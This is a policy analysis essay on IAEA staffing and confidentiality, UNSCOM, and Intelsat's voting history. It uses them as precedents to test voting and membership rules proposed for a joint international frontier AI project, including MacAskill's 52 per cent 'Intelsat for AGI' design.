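Type C is for donors in developing countries whose currencies are not convertible. Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, recruits donated experts for the agency. Its *International Atomic Energy Agency Cost Free Expert (CFE) Opportunities* describes Type A as the most common arrangement for Americans.

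"Safeguards Confidential" is the IAEA's classification for sensitive information it obtains through its safeguards work. The agency gives type A experts access to this information, but not type B experts, because of the secrecy clauses in its agreements with the countries it inspects. The standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, forbids the agency to pass such information to any state, organisation or person, except staff members who need it for their safeguards duties. Type A experts are staff members, but type B experts are contractors paid by a foreign government, so showing them a plant's inventory would amount to giving it to an outsider.

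A type A expert answers to the director-general, but the donor still has some control over the appointment. The donor proposes at least three candidates, from whom the agency chooses, and must send the money before the agency makes an offer. An extension also needs the donor's agreement, so a government that dislikes an expert's conclusions can let the job end, though it cannot order the expert to change them.

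To limit what a donor can gain, the agency bars type A experts from managing or supervising people, representing the agency, formulating policy and making decisions. They may join inspections but may not serve as inspectors or sign for the agency, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory. These limits prevent a member from buying a senior post, but they do less to restrain an analyst who influences a decision by writing the first draft of an assessment.

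ITER's project associates resemble type B experts, because their home institutes still employ them. A joint AI project could copy the IAEA's distinction. Members could lend engineers for many tasks, but only people on the project's own contracts would have access to model weights. Those people would answer to the project while they worked there, though they would still take what they knew with them when they left.

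### What the United States pays for

The United States has run a support programme for IAEA safeguards since 1977. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Cost-Free Experts* (2004) reports that the programme had sponsored more than 170 cost-free experts by March 2004, or about six a year.

| 2022 | All members | United States | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | $417.9m | $105.0m | 25% |
| Voluntary cash for safeguards | $27.4m | $17.6m | 64% |
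| Technical support tasks for safeguards | 410 | 105 | 26% |

The European Commission had 35 of the tasks, Russia 12 and China 3. The United States also gave the safeguards programme $13.1 million in kind, such as sample analysis in American laboratories. Voluntary cash contributions from all members paid for 35 cost-free experts in the programme and 24 junior professional officers, who are young specialists sponsored by their governments. These are small numbers in a department that had about 730 staff in 2010, but the donated experts work mostly in the divisions that supply the inspectors with tools and analysis.

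The donor decides which of the agency's requests for help to fund. In Washington, this is done by a committee from the Departments of Energy, State and Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its members also meet the agency's safeguards staff every year to hear about the projects' progress (US Mission in Vienna, 2009). An outside government therefore regularly learns about the agency's technical plans, although it has no right to the inspection data.

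Other members accepted some of this dependence deliberately. They wanted the IAEA to inspect rather than do research, so they left it with little research capacity. In 2007, for example, the agency proposed an automatic system to check cylinders of uranium at enrichment plants. Two American national laboratories developed the methods with US money, the agency formally requested a prototype in 2013, and one of the laboratories delivered it in February 2022.

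The IAEA lets donors pay for better cameras, but not for inspections or inspectors' salaries. The official reason, according to GAO, is that core work cannot depend on voluntary money, which might stop. The rule also means that no government directly pays the people who enter its rivals' nuclear plants. But it makes the number of inspectors depend on the regular budget, which members have generally refused to increase faster than inflation. Rising prices cut that budget's purchasing power by 11 per cent in the fifteen months to October 2022. The secretariat estimated that it needed a 9.9 per cent adjustment for 2023, and the General Conference approved 4.9 per cent.

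Tariq Rauf, who once headed the office that coordinated the agency's verification policy, thinks American support went beyond equipment. He told Gevorgyan (2026, *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*) that much of the momentum for the "state-level" approach came from the United States, including from nuclear weapons laboratories that funded related initiatives. This approach bases inspections on the routes a country might take to a bomb, not only on the material and plants it has declared. The approach matters politically because it affects which countries get the most scrutiny.

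People recently recruited from these laboratories do work on such questions. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Meet the People of IAEA Safeguards* profiles a cost-free expert from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, who works in the section for safeguards concepts. The expert describes examining how policy, technical measures and implementation choices interact at the level of a whole state. This is legitimate work for a specialist, and it does not show that Washington dictated the approach. Rauf also notes that the secretariat consults members about its methods. When members negotiated the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, they refused some of the powers the agency wanted.

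### Who may see a country's secrets

Members of the IAEA pay the agency to collect information that most of them may never see, whereas members of ITER and ESA expect a share of the knowledge they pay for. Under the standard safeguards agreement, even the Board may receive only what it needs to oversee the work. An American governor can read the director-general's conclusions about an Iranian plant but has no general right to the inspectors' files. The same need-to-know rule applies inside the secretariat, so an inspector who covers Brazil is not entitled to the records on Japan. Article VII of the Statute also forbids all staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information.

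These rules are much better at stopping formal requests than leaks. Diplomats regularly pass the director-general's restricted reports to journalists soon after the Board receives them. Former employees remain bound to secrecy, but the agency can do little to enforce that duty once they work for a government.

As a further protection, an inspected country may refuse individual inspectors. The director-general must propose each inspector to the government, stating their nationality and grade, and the government can withdraw its consent later. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the director-general can refer the matter to the Board.

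This narrow veto over staff lets a government keep out spies, but a government with something to hide can also use it to remove the inspectors who know its programme best. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its consent for several experienced inspectors who, according to the agency, made up about a third of the core group assigned to the country. The agency could send others, but they would need time to learn what their predecessors knew.

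The agency also receives intelligence that governments gather by spying on one another. Article VIII of the Statute says members should provide any information they judge would be helpful to the agency. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the plants it had declared. The agency's earlier failure to detect the programme made it hard to argue that it should rely only on what governments chose to tell it about their own activities.

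Intelligence from governments creates a problem of fairness, as Rauf explained to Gevorgyan. A government may tell the agency that another country is buying equipment on the black market, but insist that the agency hide both the source and the material from the accused country. The agency cannot independently verify an intelligence report, so it can use the report to ask questions but then has to find its own evidence, such as satellite images, purchase records or traces of uranium. The accused country has to answer a charge without seeing the documents behind it. A forger or a hostile intelligence service could exploit this, so the agency depends heavily on the quality of its own analysts.

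### UNSCOM and the use of borrowed inspectors

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) shows what can happen when inspectors stay on their governments' payrolls. The Security Council created it in April 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA handled the nuclear programme. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and kept paying them.

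This quickly gave UNSCOM weapons specialists, and the results were often impressive. In 1995 its investigation into Iraq's imports of material for growing bacteria helped force Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons. From 1996 UNSCOM also used eavesdropping equipment and intelligence specialists from member governments to find out how Iraq was hiding documents and equipment. The Iraqi units that guarded these secrets also protected Saddam Hussein, so messages intercepted to help inspectors could also help a foreign air force find him.

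In early 1999 American newspapers, including *The Washington Post*, reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to spy on the Iraqi military for its own purposes, without UNSCOM's knowledge. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq never let UNSCOM back in. The reports seemed to confirm what Iraq had long alleged, although Iraq also had its own reasons to obstruct the inspections.

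In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were United Nations employees. Its head, Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA until 1997, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them inspection findings in return. The reform addressed the conflict of loyalty that came with loaned staff, though it could not have prevented a determined intelligence service from secretly recruiting an employee. A joint AI project therefore needs both contracts that forbid spying and its own security staff to detect it.

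### Iraq, Amano and Iran

A written ban on staff taking instructions from governments is tested only when a powerful member wants a particular answer. In early 2003 the United States argued that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. It cited aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, supposedly to enrich uranium, and documents about a purchase of uranium from Niger. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director-general, told the Security Council that the Niger documents were not authentic, and that inspectors had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets and no sign of a revived programme. American investigators searched Iraq after the invasion and reached the same conclusion about the programme.

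ElBaradei's findings contradicted the United States, the IAEA's largest contributor, on the question it cared about most, which is strong evidence of the secretariat's independence. They did not stop the invasion, which began less than two weeks later. The United States then opposed a third term for ElBaradei. *The Washington Post* reported in December 2004 that American officials had intercepted his telephone calls with Iranian diplomats and were looking for material to use against him. The United States could not win enough support on the Board to replace him and dropped its opposition in June 2005. A veto like the one each ITER member holds would have allowed it to block his reappointment.

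American officials continued to regard ElBaradei as too soft on Iran, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *WikiLeaks cable portrays IAEA chief as 'in US court'*. They were much happier with his successor, Amano. A second leaked cable, the US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA: Amano Ready for Prime Time* (2009), describes a meeting that September at which Amano repeatedly told the American ambassador that he was "solidly in the U.S. court" on every key strategic decision, including senior appointments and the handling of Iran.

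The cable is damaging, but it is a diplomat's account of what a newly chosen official said to an important supporter. Diplomats like to report that they have influence, and new officials like to please the people who helped them win. Amano also said he would have to make concessions to developing countries, which he thought were right to demand fairness and independence from him. In July he had told the Americans that he would be neither tough nor soft on Iran. The US Mission in Vienna saw the months until he took office as a chance to influence him before his agenda "collides with the IAEA Secretariat bureaucracy", and evidently expected the permanent staff to resist.

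Those staff disagreed among themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2009), an American research institute, reported that part of the secretariat consistently wanted softer wording than the safeguards department did. A director-general can therefore change what the agency tells the Board by choosing which advisers to keep, without ordering an inspector to alter a measurement. Amano told American diplomats in July that Rauf "was out" and that he wanted someone closer to his own thinking, which they welcomed.

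Rauf told Gevorgyan in 2026 that after ElBaradei left, people saw the new director-general, Amano, as closer to the United States, and that some evidence appeared to support them. Rauf is not a neutral judge of Amano, who had wanted to replace him. But the cables, which the American mission wrote for its own government, independently support the point.

Amano's later conduct fits less well with the idea that he simply followed Washington. In 2017 and 2018, as the Trump administration attacked and then left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, his inspectors continued to report that Iran was meeting its nuclear commitments. He may have sympathized with American aims in general but been unwilling to misreport what the inspectors found. The cables show a risk of capture through appointments and priorities, but not that anyone falsified a result.

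Iran's complaints have become much sharper since June 2025. The agency published a critical report on 31 May, the Board voted against Iran on 12 June, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. Iranian officials accused Rafael Grossi, the director-general since 2019, of helping to make the war possible, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July. Grossi replied that the inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb, and that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility. Rauf denies that the agency's report was the basis for military action, and credits Grossi with restoring the agency's reputation for technical independence.

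The dispute continued in November 2026. After the agency again asked Iran to let inspections resume, an Iranian foreign ministry spokesman called it one-sided and biased, according to Patrika's *परमाणु निरीक्षण पर फिर टकराव* (2026). Iran's mission in Vienna accused Grossi of a double standard in his response to attacks on nuclear facilities, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran’s Vienna mission slams Grossi’s ‘selective outrage’ over attacks on nuclear facilities* (2026). Press TV also reported, in *IAEA’s politicized use of safeguards undermines its impartiality* (2026), that Russia's envoy agreed that the agency was becoming more partial. At the end of the month, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation rejected the inspection demands and called on the agency to condemn the strikes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation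 of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026).

Iran has an obvious interest in discrediting its inspectors, and neither Iran nor Russia is neutral. But part of Iran's worry does not depend on the inspectors being biased. An accurate report on a bombed site would show what had survived, and if it leaked, the attackers would know where to strike next. Staff rules cannot solve that problem, because safeguards require a country to reveal where its nuclear material is, and Iran no longer trusts that doing so is safe.

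Grossi also has a personal reason to stay on good terms with powerful governments. In September 2026 he was one of seven candidates for UN secretary-general, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?*. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a candidate in the Security Council. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported that the council had not agreed on anyone by early December. There is no sign that the campaign has changed a safeguards finding, but the IAEA's Statute does not expressly stop a director-general from seeking a job that depends on the governments the agency inspects or reports to. A waiting period between the two posts would remove the incentive, though it might also deter some good candidates.

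## Intelsat: a dominant member whose own company ran the system

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built the first global system of communications satellites. At the start the United States had the technology and most of the votes, and an American company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), ran the system. Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation in the later talks on permanent rules, called early Intelsat "very much a creature of the United States" in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). The new rules took effect in 1973, ended the American veto and removed COMSAT as manager by 1979. None of the other four projects had such a dominant member, but a joint AI project that included the United States probably would.

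### The interim agreements of 1964

*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) reproduces the two linked texts that the founders opened for signature in August 1964. One was an agreement between governments. The other, the Special Agreement, was for the investors, which were either governments or bodies that governments chose, such as post offices and telephone companies. Each investor's quota set its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes.

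| Investors from | Votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Twelve other European states | 9.9 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Japan | 2.0 |

The quotas followed forecasts of telephone traffic. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), long-distance domestic calls also counted, which raised the American quota because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Forethought puts that quota at 60.1 per cent, but the treaty's annex lists 61.0. Newcomers could take up to 17 per cent of the votes, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion. A quota of 61.0 could therefore fall no lower than 50.6, which is still a majority, whereas 60.1 could have fallen to 49.9.

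An Interim Committee of the investors governed the system. Ordinary matters needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could decide them alone as long as members with at least 8.5 other votes attended. On fourteen listed matters, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and launches, the United States also needed the support of other members with 12.5 votes. If the Committee had not decided after 60 days, this requirement fell to 8.5 votes for some of these matters, but only for the first satellites and the basic global system. It stayed at 12.5 for later generations of satellites.

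The other members could never pass anything over American opposition, because they had only 39 votes between them. Their power to block depended on whether the Europeans stayed together. The United States needed 12.5 votes from other members to pass a listed decision, and Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so a united Europe could block it. After 60 days, the United States needed only 8.5 votes, so Europe could block the decision only if at least one of those three countries also refused. Britain had 8.4 votes, a tenth of a vote too few to meet this lower requirement alone.

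The Banzhaf index of voting power shows how much the rule mattered, if each group votes as a bloc.

| Decision | Votes needed | United States | Europe | Canada, Australia and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | More than 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Listed matters | 73.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Some listed matters after 60 days | 69.5 | 60% | 20% | 20% |

According to Forethought, the United States had insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan in the negotiations to counterbalance the Europeans, and the 60-day rule let those countries do the same in the Committee.

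Europe's power to block decisions also weakened as Intelsat grew. Once newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4 per cent of the votes, they could join Canada, Australia and Japan to give the United States the 12.5 per cent it needed from other members. The United States would then need no European support, even for the most important decisions. In practice the Committee made most decisions unanimously, but its members knew how a vote would turn out.

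### COMSAT as member and manager

Congress created COMSAT in 1962 as a private company with some public control. Telephone and telegraph companies held half the shares and the public held the other half. Each group had six of the 15 directors, and the President appointed the other three. The telephone companies also used undersea cables, which competed with satellites. In another interview for the COMSAT History Project, Ted Westfall said there was "no question" that the companies' directors on COMSAT's board had a conflict of interest.

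COMSAT was both the American investor in Intelsat and its manager. As investor, it cast 61 votes in the Committee. As manager, it drafted the annual programme and budget, recommended which satellites to build, chose the contractors and signed the contracts in its own name. It needed the Committee's approval for contracts above $500,000.

Suppose COMSAT wanted to buy a $10 million satellite from a particular company. Its engineers would assess the bids and write the recommendation, and its representative would then vote for it. Opponents would need more than 26.5 votes to stop the purchase, and would have to make their case largely from information COMSAT had supplied. Even if they stopped it, they could not buy a different satellite without COMSAT's votes. A governing body would usually dismiss a manager that misled it, but the Committee could not replace COMSAT because the treaty named it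 as manager.

The agreements gave the other members some protection. COMSAT had to open its accounts to Committee members and give them the information they needed to do their work. It could not set its own fee, because the fee was one of the fourteen listed matters.

COMSAT also had a head start. It had ordered Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, before the agreements existed, and the other investors had to pay their share of what it had already spent. Its staff gained experience that nobody else on the Committee had. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Martin Votaw* (1984), Votaw, an engineer, recalled being responsible for the engineering and contracts of every satellite from Early Bird to the eighth Intelsat IV. He said he spent the last four years of that work inside the contractor's plant in California.

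The United States government was another possible source of conflict. In early 1964 COMSAT was negotiating to supply satellite links to the Defense Department while also asking Europeans to invest. Records in the US Department of State's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues* include a report that Sweden and Austria refused to join a system that reserved half its capacity for the American military. A British official said the European governments' conference on satellite communications had discussed the idea and decided it was a "political non-starter". The armed forces eventually built separate satellites.

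### What the other members objected to

Before joining Intelsat, the Europeans put contracts and technical knowledge on the agenda they proposed for a meeting with the Americans in Rome in February 1964. The agreements gave them limited concessions on both.

COMSAT and the Committee were to buy the best equipment at the best price, and to try to spread the work in proportion to quotas only if bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. Unlike ESA's geographical return, this rule could not help a country whose companies were less competitive, and American companies led the construction of the first four generations of satellites. A split exactly proportional to quotas would still have given American industry 61 per cent of the work.

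Contractors had to disclose inventions and data from Intelsat work to the Committee. Companies in any member country could use them free of charge, but only for Intelsat's own system. A French company, for example, could not apply them to a separate European satellite. The rule also excluded rockets, which the Europeans most lacked. Members could nominate technicians to help assess designs, but COMSAT had to approve each nominee.

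By 1968 the main complaint was about control. *INTELSAT Conference Issues* (1968), internal briefing papers by State Department officials including Stephen Doyle, summarises what other governments wanted. Several proposed replacing COMSAT with an international secretariat. France suggested keeping COMSAT as the technical manager while a secretariat handled policy and money. The European group of telecommunications governments demanded that no one country, and no two or three of the largest investors together, should be able to impose or prevent a decision.

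The United States defended the existing system when the conference on permanent rules opened in 1969. It argued that COMSAT had signed contracts effectively on behalf of all the members and could continue to do so (INTELSAT, *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements*, 1969). This would have left Intelsat a partnership that acted through an American company. Canada, West Germany and India instead jointly proposed a new management body and new voting rules (INTELSAT, *List of Documents*, 1969).

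### The permanent rules

The talks took 27 months. In 1970, Japan and Australia put together a compromise that resolved many of the disputes, and governments settled the rest in May 1971. The resulting *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) made Intelsat a legal entity that owned its satellites. The agreement also divided power among three bodies.

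| Body | Members | Voting | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | Governments | One vote each, two thirds needed | Broad policy, treaty amendments, confirming the director-general |
| Meeting of Signatories | Investors | One vote each, two thirds needed | General rules on charges and access, raising the limit on capital |
| Board of Governors | Larger investors and groups of smaller ones | Weighted by use of the satellites | Budgets, contracts, choice of satellites, running the system |

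The two bodies whose members had equal votes had the less important powers. American officials had planned this. *INTELSAT Conference Issues* advised giving the Assembly whatever would "enhance its prestige and sense of reality" without taking basic decisions away from the Board. The treaty also barred each body from interfering with the others' powers, so the Assembly could not overrule the Board on a contract.

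No Governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the Board's votes, and the other Governors shared any excess equally. If the United States was entitled to 50 per cent on a Board of 25, for example, each of the other 24 Governors would receive an extra 0.42 percentage points. Important decisions needed the approval of either at least four Governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the Governors, however few votes they held.

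The head-count rule did more than the 40 per cent cap to end the veto. With 40 per cent of the votes, the United States could still prevent the others from reaching two thirds. But on a Board of 25, any 22 Governors could now outvote it, so to block a decision it needed three others to vote against or abstain. The cap mainly made it harder for the United States to pass its own proposals, because it now needed another 26.7 per cent of the votes to reach two thirds, instead of 16.7.

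These rules gave the Europeans almost exactly what they had asked for in 1968. Three Governors could neither pass a decision nor block one, however many votes they had. American officials had thought that a ban on vetoes by any two members would make little difference, because the United States could almost always find two allies. Under the final rule, the United States needed three allies to block a decision.

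COMSAT gave up management in stages. It received a six-year contract to run the technical side, while a secretary-general took over finance and administration. The secretary-general could watch COMSAT negotiate major contracts but could not take part or supervise COMSAT. A director-general was to take office by the end of 1976 and supervise COMSAT until its contract ended in early 1979. The Board needed the Assembly's approval to appoint the director-general, but not to dismiss one for cause. The overlap gave the new staff time to learn the work before they took charge. It also left COMSAT running the technical side for almost fifteen years in all. The treaty still required the director-general to contract out as much technical work as practicable, and Washburn expected this to keep COMSAT involved.

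The new rules also replaced the tie-break based on quotas with open international tenders and kept the automatic suspension of any investor that was three months late with a payment.

The United States had wanted a single global system, but it accepted that members could set up separate ones. A government planning an international system had to consult the Assembly, which judged whether the plan would do Intelsat significant economic harm, but its findings were only recommendations. This freedom helped the Europeans less than it appeared to, because they still needed American rockets. US State Department correspondence shows that officials dealt with assurances to Europe about separate satellites together with the Intelsat talks and European help with the post-Apollo space programme. France and Germany launched their Symphonie satellite on an American rocket in 1974. By 1985 the American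 regulator had approved private rivals to Intelsat, and Washburn observed that the United States could go ahead with them even if the Assembly objected.

### Why the United States gave ground

The interim agreement required the Committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and the United States to call a conference within three months. American officials had foreseen that they might negotiate those arrangements from a weaker position. A position paper for the 1964 Rome meeting said that American bargaining power might be "at its peak" in the first years, while the country had a monopoly on rockets and satellite technology. It predicted that Europeans would demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting COMSAT manage the interim one.

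The promise also changed who had the votes. The United States had a majority in the Committee, but *INTELSAT Conference Issues* recommended giving each government one vote at the conference. It warned that other members would resent weighted voting and see it as proof that the United States meant to dominate Intelsat. By the time the talks began, Intelsat had 69 members. The others could not force the United States to sign a treaty, but a global network needed their ground stations, and each country also had one vote in international decisions on radio frequencies.

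The Cold War made a breakdown more damaging. The United States had promoted a shared global system partly to win influence in developing countries, and an organisation it visibly controlled would have undermined that aim. Soviet negotiators had already objected, in June 1964, to the American majority. Some American officials also feared that keeping the veto would discourage the Soviet bloc from ever joining.

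These were the government's reasons more than COMSAT's. According to Washburn, the company's chairman seemed to take the outcome as a personal defeat, but its chief negotiator treated the change as a natural development. COMSAT also expected its share of the traffic to fall as other countries used the satellites more, so the cap on its votes would matter less each year.

A less generous reading is that the United States gave up control only after it had got most of what it wanted. Forethought argues that the United States cared most about early decisions, especially the choice of satellites in high orbits that could serve developing countries as well as the busy Atlantic route. By 1969 Intelsat had made that choice and achieved global coverage. By November 1968 American officials had concluded that they could not keep the veto, but they still hoped to trade it for a guarantee that COMSAT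 would remain manager for some years. The six-year contract gave them nearly what they had hoped for.

The timetable supports this view. Governments had aimed to bring the permanent rules into force by January 1970, but the rules took effect three years late. The interim rules applied until then, so the delay let the United States keep its majority and COMSAT keep running the system. The United States therefore had less reason to hurry than any other member, though there is no evidence that it deliberately stalled.

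Both accounts can be true. The 1964 promise made the United States negotiate, and giving up the veto was a real concession, but the United States made it when its lead was shrinking and the system was already working. Intelsat is therefore a weak precedent for William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", because a leader in AI might use its early systems to extend its lead. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to give up later influence if its dominance is growing. In that case, a date for new talks would protect the other members only if the interim rules expired on that date, or if the leader automatically lost votes until it agreed to new rules.

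## Proposed voting rules for a joint frontier AI project

Companies, mainly in the United States and China, build today's frontier AI models, and no group of states builds them jointly. Bostrom noted in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that no international organisation ran such an effort, and Leicht still described the idea as untried in *The Moonshot* (2026).

Europe comes closest with EuroHPC, an EU body that buys supercomputers for shared use. In January 2026 the EU extended EuroHPC's remit to AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres, according to EUbusiness' *EU Council paves way for the creation of AI gigafactories* (2026). The European Parliament says they are meant to provide computing power to researchers, entrepreneurs and industry. Sharing machines is much easier than agreeing on one model and who may use it.

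The rules for a joint frontier project therefore exist only on paper, and most of the proposals leave out the voting rules.

### Who would belong

The proposals differ most over whether the United States should take part. William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), puts the United States at the centre, with eight other founders. Four of them, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence with it. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is also essential to that supply, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chances that China will join later. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also proposes a project led by the United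 States, with allied governments and companies as partners.

Four other proposals are for countries that do not want to depend on American or Chinese models. Leicht wrote just after the US government had used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model, cutting off allies as a side effect. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls the proposed members "bridge powers", meaning countries that have researchers, data and computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a mainly European institution. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) would have each country take part through a company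 or laboratory, such as France's Mistral or Japan's RIKEN.

Bostrom would do without membership and let governments, funds and individuals buy shares in an AI company.

| Design | Members | Votes | Who appoints the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founding states, then others that buy in | By equity; the US holds 52% | Not stated |
| US-led partnership | The US, its allies and companies | The US decides and consults the others | Not stated |
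| Bridge-power partnership | Mid-sized AI powers, not named | Not stated | Not stated |
| CERN for AI | EU and EEA states, the UK, Switzerland and Canada | Partly by investment; thresholds left to negotiation | The members' board |
| Airbus for AI | National companies and laboratories | Not stated | Not stated |
| Middle-power project | The EU, Canada and Australia at first | Full votes for core members only; weights not stated | Not stated |
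| Shareholding model | Anyone who buys shares | By number and class of shares | The company's board, under ordinary company law |

### Testing the 52 per cent design

Only MacAskill's design specifies both vote shares and thresholds. He presents it as unfinished and expects many of the details to be wrong, but they are precise enough to test.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the eight other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that agree not to train frontier models of their own. Half of that would be split equally among these countries and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other states, companies and individuals. States would vote according to their equity, and other shareholders would have no vote.

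Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. MacAskill intends this because he thinks the most likely alternative is an American project over which other governments have no control, and that the United States would join only if it kept most of the control. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include the values and rules that the AI is trained to follow, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights.

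The first of those two tests is ambiguous because companies can own equity but not vote with it. The founders would have to decide whether to count that equity when calculating the two-thirds threshold.

If only equity held by voting states counts, the United States starts with 52 of the founders' 67 points, or 78 per cent, and passes the two-thirds test alone. It continues to do so until the other voting states together hold more than 26 points, because 52 points is two thirds of a total of 78 points. The eight other founders have 15 points, so later members would need more than 11 to prevent the United States from passing the test alone.

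If all equity counts, including unsold and privately held shares, the United States needs 14.7 points from other states, and the eight founders have only 15 in total. If the founders hold equal shares of just under 1.9 points, the United States needs all eight, so each has a veto until later members can supply the missing votes.

MacAskill's summary also gives the United States "52% of votes", which suggests a third method. The treaty could fix that share and divide the remaining 48 per cent among the other voters. At the start, the other eight voters would each have 6 per cent, and the United States would need the support of three.

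The table compares the three methods at the start of the project, when only the nine founders have votes and the eight hold equal shares. The last two columns use the Banzhaf index of voting power.

| What counts towards two thirds | Partners the US needs for two thirds of the votes | Partners it needs to pass both tests | US voting power, both tests | Each other founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only equity held by voting states | 0 | 5 | 25% | 9% |
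| US fixed at 52% of votes | 3 | 5 | 25% | 9% |
| All equity | 8 | 8 | 11% | 11% |

In the first two rows, the head count limits the power of the United States. A proposal passes if the United States and at least five of the eight other states support it, and 93 combinations of states meet this test. The United States is critical in all 93, and each of the other founders is critical in 35. Without the head count, the United States would have all the voting power in the first row. It also has a veto in every row, because the other states together can never hold more than 48 points.

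If only voting equity counts, selling points to states would reduce the American share of the votes, but selling them to companies would not. If companies bought all 23 points, the United States could still reach two thirds alone, even if the countries in good standing could vote with their 10 points. (They probably could not, since the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.) If states bought all 23, the United States would have 52 of 90 votes and need eight more, which one friendly government could supply by buying eight points. Later buyers do not count towards the six founders, so even a large investment by China or France could not replace a founder's consent.

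Small founders could also be left off the board, because only states that have provided more than 1 per cent of the investment get a seat. If the eight divided their 15 points according to the size of their economies, New Zealand's share would be well below 1 per cent. MacAskill does not explain how a founder without a seat would give or refuse its agreement.

#### What the draft treaty leaves out

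MacAskill's appendix contains a plain-English draft of the treaty that would give the governments signing it much less protection than the main proposal. The draft omits the founders' head count and requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions. If only voting equity counted, the United States could at first make every major decision alone. The draft's list of major decisions is also longer, and includes choosing the company that develops the AI, declaring that a country is no longer in good standing and amending the treaty.

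The draft also makes enforcement a major decision, so the United States could block any attempt to enforce the rules against it, with or without the head count.

Neither list of major decisions includes appointing the project's head, setting its budget or writing its staff rules. The lists are not exhaustive, and negotiators could add to them. But under the current draft, any unlisted decision needs only a simple majority, so the United States could choose and dismiss the head on its own. At ITER any one member can block an appointment, and at ESA 16 of the 23 members must agree.

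Permission to train large models is also missing. Under the draft, a member may allow training runs that use more than 10<sup>27</sup> computing operations in total only if the project approves, and the project can change that threshold. With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could approve its own companies' training runs and refuse a partner's.

Like the Intelsat agreements of 1964, the draft is provisional. Members must agree on permanent arrangements within five years after AGI is developed or by 2045, whichever comes first. An expert committee may decide when AGI has arrived, but MacAskill does not specify who appoints its members. If appointing them is an ordinary decision, the country with the most to lose from new rules would choose the people who determine when the five-year period begins.

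### Votes in the other designs

Belfield considered three voting systems for a project led by the United States: consensus, one vote per state, and votes partly weighted by contributions, as in the IMF. He rejected all three because they could lead to gridlock or let the other members outvote the United States. In his design, the US government decides after notifying or consulting its partners, who can object or leave.

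This gives allies at least as much formal power over ordinary decisions as MacAskill's design does, since 52 per cent of the votes is enough to settle those decisions there. Allies could gain some influence by threatening to leave, because the project would need Dutch chipmaking machines, Korean and Japanese components, and British and Canadian researchers. The threat would be weaker once a model existed, because Belfield would put the computing clusters in the United States under American security, and a departing ally would probably have to leave without the model.

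#### CERN for AI and EuroHPC

Petropoulos and colleagues would give each member state one representative on a governing board. Votes would be weighted partly by investment, and major decisions would need a supermajority of the weighted votes. Changes to how the institution works or whom it admits could also need a supermajority of the founding members. This second requirement would add little at first, when all the full members would be founders, but it would protect the founders as others joined.

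The proposed rules leave the voting thresholds to negotiation, and two of them need more thought. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each government's representative, so a minority could keep another country's nominee off the board. The European Commission might also have a seat to break ties, but this would matter only for decisions made by simple majority, because an evenly split board falls short of a supermajority.

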